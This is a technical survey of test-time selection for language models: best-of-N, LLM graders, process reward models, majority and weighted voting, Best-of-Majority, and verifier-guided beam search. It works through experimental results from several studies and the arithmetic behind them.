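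Graders that give whole-number marks often produce ties, which best-of-N has to break at random. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that ordinary judges tied on 27% of comparisons between attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers averaged the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, instead of taking the most likely mark. Increasing the number of marks in the average from 1 to 20 raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.

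Kwok and colleagues use a grader that compares candidates in pairs, and the number of possible pairs rises quickly as N grows. Comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 gradings. They instead compare each candidate with two others first, then compare only the leaders with everyone else. With three leaders, this takes 74 gradings.

Graders can also help with questions that have no single correct answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used graders that check medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria written for each question. Answers improved when the grader selected among candidates, and also when the model revised its answers under the grader's guidance. Most user requests don't come with such a list, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary use.

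The compute used to write critiques could instead be used to generate more candidates. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that, at practical compute budgets, verifiers that output a score directly, combined with voting, matched or beat generative verifiers, which write critiques.

### The base model's own confidence

The base model assigns a probability to every token it generates, so scoring an answer by the model's confidence takes almost no extra computing. The simplest score is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The sum favours short answers because every extra token lowers it, so developers usually use the average instead.

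Scoring answers only by the model's own confidence adds little information, because the most probable of many samples is roughly what the model would have written at a low temperature, including any mistake it makes confidently. More successful methods also learn from examples of correct and incorrect answers.

In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained a second copy of a small model to generate the reasoning when given the answer. A candidate's score is the average log-probability this second model assigns to the candidate's reasoning. In Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression using four given numbers to reach a target, the method selected a correct answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for majority voting. But anyone can check a Countdown answer by doing the arithmetic. The answer also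 contains most of the solution, so the reasoning is easier to predict from it than from a single number.

Another approach trains a small scorer on the base model's internal activations. *TrajSelector* (2025) used a scorer with 0.6 billion parameters. With 32 candidates, it beat majority voting by 4.61 points on average, and beat methods using process reward models of about 7 billion parameters by 4.31 to 12.21 points. The best of those methods was therefore only 0.3 points above majority voting, and the worst was 7.6 points below it.

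### Process reward models since 2023

The large advantage that Lightman and colleagues found for process reward models has not held up well outside mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary and generative versions of both outcome and process verifiers and compared all four under the same conditions. In mathematics, with human step labels, the ordinary process verifier beat the ordinary outcome verifier. Across 14 subjects, from law to physics, the two ordinary verifiers did about equally well. The generative outcome verifier was the most reliable and improved results in every subject, while the generative process verifier did poorly.

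One reason is that more steps give a process scorer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps. A correct solution with 10 steps then has a 90% chance of passing every step, but one with 100 steps has only a 37% chance. Reasoning models also often make a mistake and then correct it. Process reward models usually learn only from steps up to the first mistake, so they tend to give such solutions low scores even when the final answer is right.

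The training data was another problem. Outside mathematics, Lee and colleagues used step labels from another language model, which were less reliable than human labels. They trained the generative process verifier only on critiques that matched every label up to the first mistake. This filter changed the mix of solution lengths in the training data and left 94,156 critiques, compared with 171,780 for the outcome version.

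Results with newer reasoning models are similar. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) sampled 64 solutions per question from two small reasoning models and used a strong open process reward model to weight the solutions' votes. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, one model's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.5%, or one more correct answer out of 120 (30 problems, each run four times). The other's stayed at 83.3%. On GPQA, one model gained 0.6 points and the other lost 0.7.

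These experiments used fairly small open scorers. A learned scorer can still beat voting, as Anthropic's did on GPQA, but scoring each step does not guarantee that it will.

### Choosing well or solving the problem again

A strong grader can raise accuracy either by recognising a good candidate or by working out the answer itself and picking a candidate that matches its answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a Meta-funded study, separates the two by running each grader with and without the candidates. It calls the difference in accuracy the *Selection Increment*.

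The main test was Video-Holmes, which has 1,837 six-option questions about videos. The base model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered each question eight times. A single answer was right 55.6% of the time, the majority vote was right 58.9% of the time, and at least one of the eight answers was right for 78.8% of questions.

| Grader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when selecting | Selection Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
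| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | +17.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | +10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 |

Phi's accuracy rose the most when it was given the candidates, but picking one at random would have been more accurate. A grader that guessed at random would be right about 17% of the time without the candidates and 55.6% of the time when choosing among them, an increment of 39 points. A large increment can therefore just mean that the base model is better at the task than the grader.

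Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse beat the vote, by about 3 points out of a possible 20. This gain is uncertain because graders sometimes gave an answer that none of the candidates had proposed. When the researchers stopped counting those answers, their strongest result on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

On TempCompass, another video test, selecting with Muse was 87.2% accurate, 7.9 points better than the vote. But asking Muse directly, without the candidates, was about 1 point more accurate still and would have taken less computation. On VRBench, where the vote was right 91% of the time, both strong graders did worse.

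Weak graders also had biases unrelated to the videos. On one test, Phi chose the first option up to 8 points more often than that option was correct. When Qwen3.5-27B graded its own candidates on TempCompass, it agreed with the most common answer 95.1% of the time, so it could correct very few of the mistakes that most candidates shared. *Selecting or Solving?* recommends a grader that is clearly stronger than the base model and comes from a different model family, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

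### Why accuracy on pairs can mislead

Developers often test a scorer by how often it ranks the better of two answers higher. Best-of-N selection is a harder test, because a good answer has to outscore every bad one. Suppose a scorer ranks the only good candidate above any given bad one 90% of the time. If its errors were independent, the good candidate would outscore all of 3 bad candidates 73% of the time, but all of 15 only 21%. The drop is usually smaller in practice, because errors are correlated and there are often several good candidates. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, reports pairwise and best-of-N accuracy separately for this reason.

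Two scorers with the same accuracy on pairs of answers can perform very differently at large N, because it also matters which pairs they get wrong. Typical pairs rarely include the very high-scoring answers that decide the result at large N. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for best-of-N at any N, but there is no such guarantee for a scorer that ranks 95% of pairs correctly.

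Benchmarks can still be useful if they resemble the actual task. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 candidates on seven tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their average best-of-16 results. However, the models varied widely in quality, so the correlation mostly shows that the benchmark separates good models from poor ones. It is weaker evidence about which of the best models to choose, or what happens with thousands of candidates.

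*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found much weaker relationships when answers had to suit individual users. Its own benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results, and two others had correlations of 0.09. All of its published rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that it ranked only six reward models. With so few models, a correlation of 0.26 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

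A scorer can look better than it is because some prompts are easier than others. If easy prompts get good answers and high scores, scores and quality will be correlated across the whole dataset, even if the scorer can't tell which answer to a given prompt is best. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this on 5,000 prompts with four answers each, using GPT-5 as the judge. The correlation between score and quality was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Selecting with the judge gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect scorer would have given.

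Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it scored 67% of pairs equally. Landesberg then had the same judge compare two answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, this raised the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieved from 21% to 61%, although 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer that was easy to reject. Direct comparison had a less consistent advantage when the judge had to choose among four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

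## Majority voting, with and without scores

*Self-consistency*, or majority voting, selects an answer only by how often the candidates reach it, which none of these scorers measures. A program samples N solutions, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common one. In the eight attempts at 487 + 356 + 279, best-of-N returned 1,132, which was wrong but had the highest score. Majority voting would have returned the correct answer, 1,122, because it was the only one that occurred twice.

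Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, scored 56.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, when it generated a single answer without random sampling. Voting over 40 samples per question raised this to 74.4%. The researchers attributed the gain to sound solutions all reaching the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

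Majority voting is a selection rule like best-of-N, where a candidate's score is the share of candidates that give the same final answer. It doesn't require a trained scorer. As N grows, the score measures more precisely how common an answer is, but not whether it is right.

### What the vote settles on

As N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the base model, so the vote settles on the base model's most common answer. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) includes a proof. The speed of convergence depends on the margin γ, the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. According to *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), with m possible answers, the vote returns the most common one with probability at least 1 − (m − 1)·e^(−Nγ²/2). Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of candidates needed for the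 same guarantee.

Suppose two models each answer a question correctly 30% of the time. The first gives each of 70 wrong answers 1% of the time. The second gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and spreads the remaining 30% over other wrong answers.

| N | Vote correct, errors scattered | Vote correct, one shared error at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 81% | 35% |
| 40 | over 99% | 22% |
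| 100 | almost 100% | under 12% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | under 0.01% |

The second model's accuracy rises slightly at first, because ten votes are enough to rule out the scattered answers but not to separate 30% from 40% reliably. The gain disappears by about 20 candidates, and after that the vote does worse than a single attempt. Pass@N is the same for both models and soon approaches 100%.

Much of voting's success in practice depends on the model's wrong answers being scattered. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, at each of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. The vote reached 45% accuracy by about 64 samples and hardly improved afterwards, while pass@N climbed to 88%. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore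 came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with different wrong answers.

The gap is smaller for stronger models, and a better selection rule can correct only some of the vote's errors. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 answers from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time.

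Ma and Zhang also tried collecting more evidence before accepting the vote. Sampling eight more solutions from the same model rarely changed the result. A better method was to have the model write eight programs to solve the problem, run them, and replace the voted answer if at least six of them agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no correct answers wrong. Help from a stronger model improved a weaker model's answers, but there was no evidence that the combination beat the stronger model alone.

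### How often voting makes answers worse

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) counts the questions on which voting does harm. Bahuguna sampled two small models at least 64 times on each of the 198 four-option questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Voting over 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly with voting, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

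Average accuracy rose because the gains, though fewer, were larger. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the vote never returns it, accuracy on that question falls by 20 points. If the model gives the right answer 45% of the time and the vote always returns it, accuracy rises by 55 points. Voting over many samples lowers accuracy on any question where the model is sometimes right but its most common answer is wrong. The headline figures therefore largely reflect how hard the questions were, since the vote was wrong on 63% of them for Qwen and 69% for Llama.

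Agreement among samples is the obvious signal for deciding in advance which questions to vote on. Bahuguna tested a rule that accepts the leading answer if at least six of the first eight samples agree, and otherwise votes over 64. The rule saved about a third of the samples but left accuracy practically unchanged. Among the questions with the most agreement, Qwen's vote was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Even so, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and the vote's correctness in all twelve combinations of model and test, though never above 0.6.

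Voting over too few samples causes another kind of error. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a five-sample vote with a single answer generated at temperature zero, using models with at most a billion parameters. The vote replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems, although it corrected more answers than it spoiled in seven of eight experiments. In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes, which is weak evidence that it is the model's most common answer, and weaker evidence that it is right.

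Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, make fewer mistakes but repeat them more often. Althoubi (2026) measured this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* by switching the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, which leaves their weights unchanged. On MATH problems, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The probability of a match rose in all ten comparisons across five tests. But reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 37% to 14%, so shared errors could lead the vote to a wrong answer on far fewer questions. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

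Voting can correct few errors when a model is already very accurate. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 and other leading models of 2025 took the American law school admission test five times. When a model missed a question, it usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. Repeating the vote with fresh samples doesn't necessarily help either. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on planning software workflows and found that a repeated vote produced the same wrong winner on 24 of 25 tasks.

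### Weighting the votes

A scorer can overturn a wrong majority if it rates the shared error low enough. The *weighted vote* adds up the scores of all candidates that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. In the arithmetic example, 1,122 gets 0.81 + 0.77 = 1.58, which beats 0.90 for 1,132.

With many candidates, an answer's total is roughly N times its probability times its mean score. Suppose the scorer in the second case above gives correct candidates a mean score of 0.8 and candidates with the shared error a mean score of 0.5. The right answer then gets 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 per candidate drawn and the shared error gets 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the right answer wins despite being less common. To win, it needs a proportionally larger advantage in mean score than the shared error has in frequency. If the shared error had a probability of 50% instead, it would get 0.25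 and win.

Because the margin is narrow, the weighted vote needs many candidates to become reliable. If every correct candidate scored 0.8 and every shared error 0.5, the weighted vote would return the right answer about 77% of the time at N = 100. Best-of-N would do better with such consistent scores, since a single correct candidate would outscore all the shared errors.

Real scores are less consistent, and the weighted vote is much less vulnerable than best-of-N to rare scoring mistakes, because an overrated answer must also be common to win a large vote. Suppose 1% of the candidates are worthless but get a score of 1.0, like the overrated 1% in the earlier example. Best-of-N returns a worthless answer whenever the candidates include one. In the weighted vote, the worthless answers together get at most 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.01 per candidate drawn, against 0.24 for the right answer.

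This protection depends on the scale of the scores. Best-of-N uses only their order, but adding a constant to every score can change the result of a weighted vote. Adding 1 to each score above gives the right answer 0.30 × 1.8 = 0.54 and the shared error 0.40 × 1.5 = 0.60, so the error wins again. This matters for preference reward models because the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between scores. Their scores can also be negative, and then extra votes would count against an answer. Probabilities of being correct are better weights because they lie between 0 and 1, so no single candidate can count for more than one full vote.

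The base model's confidence has been a poor source of weights. Wang and colleagues weighted each answer by the average probability of its tokens and got 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. Althoubi tested seven confidence-based methods with eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting, and the weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. These experiments used only signals from the base model, so they don't rule out gains from a separately trained verifier.

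### Voting compared with a trained verifier

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* compared the methods using a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters and a base model about 20 times larger, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The researchers sampled 128 solutions to each AIME problem and 64 to each question in two other tests, then repeatedly drew sets of 32 from them.

| Method, N = 32 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
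|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic rule | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Best-of-N was less accurate than plain voting on all three mathematics tests, but weighting the votes by the same verifier's scores improved on plain voting. The pessimistic rule in the last row ranks answers by their average score minus a penalty of 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1), where n is the number of candidates that give the answer. At N = 32, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that occurs once and 0.16 for one that occurs ten times, so an answer that occurs only once is unlikely to be chosen, however high its score.

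The gains over plain voting are small, at 0.5 to 2.5 points. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one problem. The published margins of error cover the random choice of candidates but not the choice of problems. Still, the verifier adds almost no computing time. It scored 32 solutions in 1.7 seconds on one GPU, while generating them took 24 minutes. A generative verifier that checked each solution twice took 57 minutes, though it performed better when the compute budget was large enough.

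Korman's October 2026 experiment shows where a verifier helps and where it hurts. The verifier, described above, scores a candidate by how well a second model can predict the candidate's reasoning from its answer. Korman drew 32 candidates per question from a very small model, excluded questions where the candidates were all right or all wrong, and split the rest by whether correct candidates were in the minority.

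| Test | Correct candidates | Questions | Random choice | Majority vote | Korman's verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K | Majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |
| Countdown | Minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown | Majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

On GSM8K, the verifier got about 27 more questions right than voting when correct candidates were in the minority, and about 23 fewer when they were in the majority. Overall accuracy was therefore almost the same, at 76.5% for the verifier and 75.4% for voting. Using this split to choose a method for a new question would require knowing the right answer.

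Korman writes that voting can do no better than random choice when correct candidates are in the minority. The Countdown results contradict this, since voting was correct about twice as often as random choice. A correct answer with 30% of the votes can still be the most common one if the other votes are spread across many different wrong answers.

### Best-of-Majority

Another way to combine the two methods is to use frequency only to exclude rare answers. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) call their version *Best-of-Majority*. It groups the candidates by final answer, discards every answer whose share of the candidates is below a threshold, and returns the remaining answer with the highest score. In their experiments, an answer's score was the average score of the candidates that gave it.

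Rare answers are excluded because a scorer can be completely wrong about them and still be accurate on average, whereas a large error on a common answer would raise the average error. Suppose scores and true quality both run from 0 to 1, and the scorer's mean squared error over the base model's answers is 0.01. An answer with a probability of 1% can have an error of 1, the largest possible, because 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. An answer with a probability of 25% can have an error of at most 0.2, because 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01.

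Di and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let p be the base model's probability of giving the best answer, ε² the scorer's mean squared error, and e its error on the best answer itself. If the threshold is ¾p, the expected loss in true quality compared with the best answer is at most about e + 2ε/√p, plus a term that vanishes as N grows. A larger N therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee. They also construct cases in which the loss from best-of-N does increase with N, in proportion to ε√N, until it reaches its maximum. Finally, they prove that no other selection method can improve on their worst-case bound by more than a constant factor.

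They also prove that voting, weighted or not, can fail even when every score is exact. For example, suppose the best answer has a quality of 1 and a probability of 15%, while a mediocre answer has a quality of 0.5 and a probability of 40%. The weighted vote gives the best answer 0.15 and the mediocre one 0.20, so it selects the mediocre one. Best-of-Majority selects the best answer as long as the threshold doesn't exclude it. The weighted vote fails this way only when some answers deserve partial credit. If every wrong answer correctly scored zero, it would return the right answer whenever the candidates included it.

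The right threshold depends on p, which nobody knows for a new question. A threshold that is too high excludes the right answer, and one that is too low lets overrated answers through. Di and colleagues tested several thresholds on 500 MATH problems, with 500 candidates per problem from a small Qwen model and an open reward model trained for mathematics. Majority voting was 86.4% accurate, and choosing the highest average score without a threshold was 83.6% accurate. Best-of-Majority got between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. With the best threshold, which the researchers found using the same 500 problems, it solved five more problems than voting.

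Best-of-Majority's advantage over best-of-N became clearer as N grew. In tests on AIME 2024 problems with up to 2,000 candidates, best-of-N tended to get worse as candidates were added, while Best-of-Majority stayed roughly level and beat both other methods from 200 candidates on. The frequency threshold in that range was 0.5%, so at N = 200 it excluded only answers that occurred once.

### Matching the answers

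Every method that counts votes needs a way to tell when two candidates give the same answer. This is easy for multiple-choice questions and harder for mathematics, where 1/2, 0.5 and 50% may mean the same thing. If a program treats different forms as different answers, a right answer with 30% of the votes can split into two forms with 15% each and lose to a wrong answer with 20%. Mathematics experiments therefore usually use software to check whether two expressions are equivalent.

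Two correct programs rarely have identical text, so developers compare the programs' behaviour. They run every candidate on the same inputs and group the programs that produce the same outputs. The competitive-programming system AlphaCode did this with inputs written by a separate model, and submitted programs from the largest groups. The method works without the correct outputs because it only checks whether the programs' outputs match. But programs based on the same misreading of the task also end up in the same group, and programs whose outputs match on every tested input can still differ on others.

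For free text, one option is to have a language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, then count the votes for each meaning. This suits short factual answers. For longer ones, a 2023 method from Google called universal self-consistency has a model read all the candidates at once and choose the one most consistent with the rest.

An older approach from speech recognition and machine translation, *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, scores each candidate by its average similarity to the others. If similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 for all other pairs, this is the same as majority voting. With a graded measure of similarity, the method can choose among candidates that are all different, but the result depends heavily on the measure. For example, a measure based on wording may rate two medical answers as nearly identical even though they give different doses.

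## Scoring unfinished answers during generation

Best-of-N and voting choose an answer only after every candidate is finished, so they use as much computing on a solution that goes wrong in its first line as on one that succeeds. *Verifier-guided decoding* scores unfinished answers, called *prefixes*, as the base model writes them, and continues only the most promising. The scorer is usually a process reward model or a *value model*, which estimates how likely a prefix is to end in a correct answer.

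### Step-level beam search

The simplest method is *step-level beam search*, where a step is typically a line or paragraph of reasoning. A search that keeps four prefixes and tries four continuations of each works like this:

1. Sample 16 versions of the first step.
2. Score the 16 prefixes and keep the best four.
3. Sample four versions of the next step for each prefix kept, which gives 16 longer prefixes.
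4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers are finished, then choose one by score or by vote.

Best-of-N is a special case, as Joo and Klabjan (2026) note in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. If each prefix gets only one continuation, the program has no surplus prefixes to discard, so it writes 16 separate answers and the scores make no difference until the end.

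Several variants change what the program compares or when it discards candidates. Block best-of-N samples several blocks of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the highest-scoring one, and continues from there. Lookahead search continues each prefix for a few more steps before scoring it. Tree search keeps the rejected prefixes so it can go back to them. Its simplest form, best-first search, always extends the highest-scoring prefix in the tree. *Monte Carlo tree search* walks down the tree many times, favouring branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. On each walk it adds a step, lets the base model finish the answer, and uses the finished answer's score to update the average score of every prefix along the path.

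### Why pruning saves computation

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,024 tries, so best-of-8 includes a correct solution less than 1% of the time. A search that tries eight continuations at each step and keeps one also samples 80 steps in total. With a perfect scorer, it fails at a step only when all eight continuations are wrong, which happens one time in 256, so it completes a correct solution 96% of the time.

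Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that the saving can grow exponentially with the length of the answer if the scorer gives the exact chance that each prefix will lead to a good answer. Computing that chance exactly is usually intractable, so real scorers only estimate it.

A similar result holds for searches without a trained step scorer. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a beam search that ranks prefixes by how likely the base model is to write them, and uses a reward model only on the finished answers. The search has to estimate these likelihoods by sampling. If the right token has a probability of 1/C at every step, plain beam search can need more than C²/16 samples per prefix (about 156 for C = 50) to have an even chance of keeping the right answer. This is because there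 are so many rare tokens that a few turn up often enough by chance to push the right one out. Dropping tokens with a low sampled frequency makes the number of samples needed per prefix roughly proportional to C, and the total number then grows only polynomially with the answer's length.

The theorem assumes that, at every length, the right answer's prefix is more likely than any other prefix of that length. This condition is so strong that, if it held, always picking the most likely token (temperature zero) would already produce the right answer. The theorem is therefore most relevant to models whose token probabilities the user can't see.

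### A discarded path cannot return

Best-of-N selects once per question, after the answers are finished, whereas beam search selects at every step and can make a mistake each time. If beam search discards every good prefix, it can't recover one later. With a 5% chance of this at each step, only 60% of searches still have a good prefix after ten steps, and 21% do after 30.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that beam search can fail even with a perfectly accurate estimate of average prospects. Suppose one opening always leads to an answer with a quality of 0.5, while another leads to a perfect answer 20% of the time and a worthless one otherwise. The first has the higher average, so a search that keeps only one prefix discards the second and never finds the perfect answer. If the base model uses both openings equally often, best-of-20 with an accurate scorer finds a perfect answer 88% of the time.

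Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much such losses matter. They ran step-level beam search with two open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and 500 MATH problems. Either a value model or a process reward model guided each search, which tried eight continuations of each prefix it kept. They compared the search's pass@N with that of repeated sampling that produced the same number of finished answers.

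Search was well ahead when each method produced a single answer. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led by more than 20 points, but repeated sampling was ahead at 16 answers and led by about 5 points at 32. The reversal was much larger on MATH. The table shows search's lead over repeated sampling with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points, at three of MATH's five difficulty levels.

| Scorer | Finished answers | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) |
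|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

Search tried eight continuations per prefix, so it used more computing than the other method, generating roughly eight times as much text for each finished answer. Some of its early lead therefore came from extra sampling, and its later losses are more striking because they happened despite the extra computing.

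These figures also don't directly measure the accuracy of a single chosen answer. Varied answers raise Pass@N, but 32 answers from one search often share their early steps, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Without an automatic check to pick the answer, the gap in final accuracy could be much smaller than 38 points.

Yu and colleagues investigated why searches failed by having the base model finish each prefix several times. They called a prefix valid if any of those attempts reached the right answer. The searches used the value model to keep eight of 64 prefixes at each step. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and test, the value model had discarded every valid prefix at some step. In the rest, the base model had failed to produce a valid prefix. Some of the discarded valid prefixes probably had little chance of leading to the right answer, since one correct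 attempt in 16 was enough to count as valid on MATH.

Choosing prefixes almost at random kept a valid one more often than choosing the eight with the highest scores. The random draw favoured higher scores only slightly, with a prefix scoring 1 about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one scoring 0. This raised the success rate of the selection step by 6.1 points on MATH, and by 11.2 points when the scorer had not trained on problems of that difficulty. A random draw is more varied but also keeps more bad prefixes, and the experiment did not measure the accuracy of complete searches run this way.

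### How bad prefixes outrank good ones

Joo and Klabjan explain these failures mathematically. They model a prefix's score as the sum of its true value, a bounded bias and a normally distributed random error that is independent of the other errors. The bound on the bias and the typical size of the error never increase from one step to the next, because the outcome becomes clearer as the solution progresses. The winner's curse then applies at every step. Bad prefixes often outnumber good ones, which gives them more chances of a large error in their favour.

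Suppose there are g good prefixes and b bad ones. Let σ be the standard deviation of the random error, and Γ the largest lead that any good prefix has over any bad one before random error. The theorem says that, for any cutoff λ, a bad prefix outranks every good one with probability at least

Φ(λ/σ)^g × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^b]

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The first factor is the chance that every good prefix has an error below λ. The second is the chance that at least one bad prefix has an error above Γ + λ, which is enough to overtake them all.

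For example, suppose every good prefix leads every bad one by 2σ, and only one prefix in 16 is good. With the best choice of λ, the theorem shows that the top-scoring prefix has at least about a 20% chance of being bad. Calculated directly, the chance is about 40%, but it falls to about 1% if eight of the 16 are good. The same scorer is therefore much less reliable when the base model is weak and produces few good prefixes.

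Keeping more prefixes helps. In the case with one good prefix, keeping the four highest-scoring prefixes lowers the chance of losing the good one from 40% to about 11%, because it is lost only if at least four bad prefixes outrank it. But if every step carried that 11% risk, only about 30% of searches would still have a good prefix after ten steps.

### Keeping prefixes that differ

Real scoring errors are often shared, since a scorer that overrates one line of attack will probably overrate every variation on it. Four versions of the same mistake can then fill the beam. Joo and Klabjan propose a selection rule called *maximin*, which takes the place of keeping the highest scores:

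1. Score every prefix with the process reward model.
2. Measure how similar each pair of prefixes is, using the reward model's internal representations. Similarity is 1 for identical prefixes and close to 0 for very different ones.
3. For a possible set of prefixes to keep, add up the scores. Then add up the similarities over all ordered pairs in the set, including each prefix with itself, and take the square root.
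4. Multiply the square root by a weight B and subtract it from the total score.
5. Keep the set with the highest result, extend its prefixes, and repeat.

Suppose the program keeps two prefixes and B is 0.2. Two nearly identical prefixes scoring 0.90 and 0.88 together score 1.78 − 0.2 × √4 = 1.38. Pairing the 0.90 prefix with an unrelated one scoring 0.80 gives 1.70 − 0.2 × √2 = 1.42, so the program keeps the more varied pair.

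The square root comes from a worst-case calculation. If similar prefixes have similar errors, and B limits how large and uneven those errors can be, then the penalty equals the most that the set's total score could be wrong by. Maximin picks the set with the highest guaranteed total. The true errors are unknown, so the program sets B from how much the reward model's scores vary within each solution. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the program builds one greedily and then improves it by swapping prefixes one at a time. These steps added less than 0.3% to the running time with 16 candidates.

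Joo and Klabjan tested the rule with two small base models and a reward model of 1.5 billion parameters. Their comparison with best-of-N is fairer than the one by Yu and colleagues, since beam search generated N continuations at each step in total. These are the results for N = 64 on the two larger tests:

| Base model | Test | Best-of-N | Plain beam search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
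| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GSM8K | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

The full experiment had 16 combinations of model, test and N. Plain beam search did worse than best-of-N in nine of them, while maximin beat best-of-N in 11 and never did worse. Maximin's accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below plain beam search's to 7.8 points above it, and was about 2 points higher on average. The paper's headline gain of 17–35% is an average of relative improvements, and the AIME competitions inflate it because the models solved so few of their problems. In one case accuracy doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, which is four more correct answers in 90 attempts.

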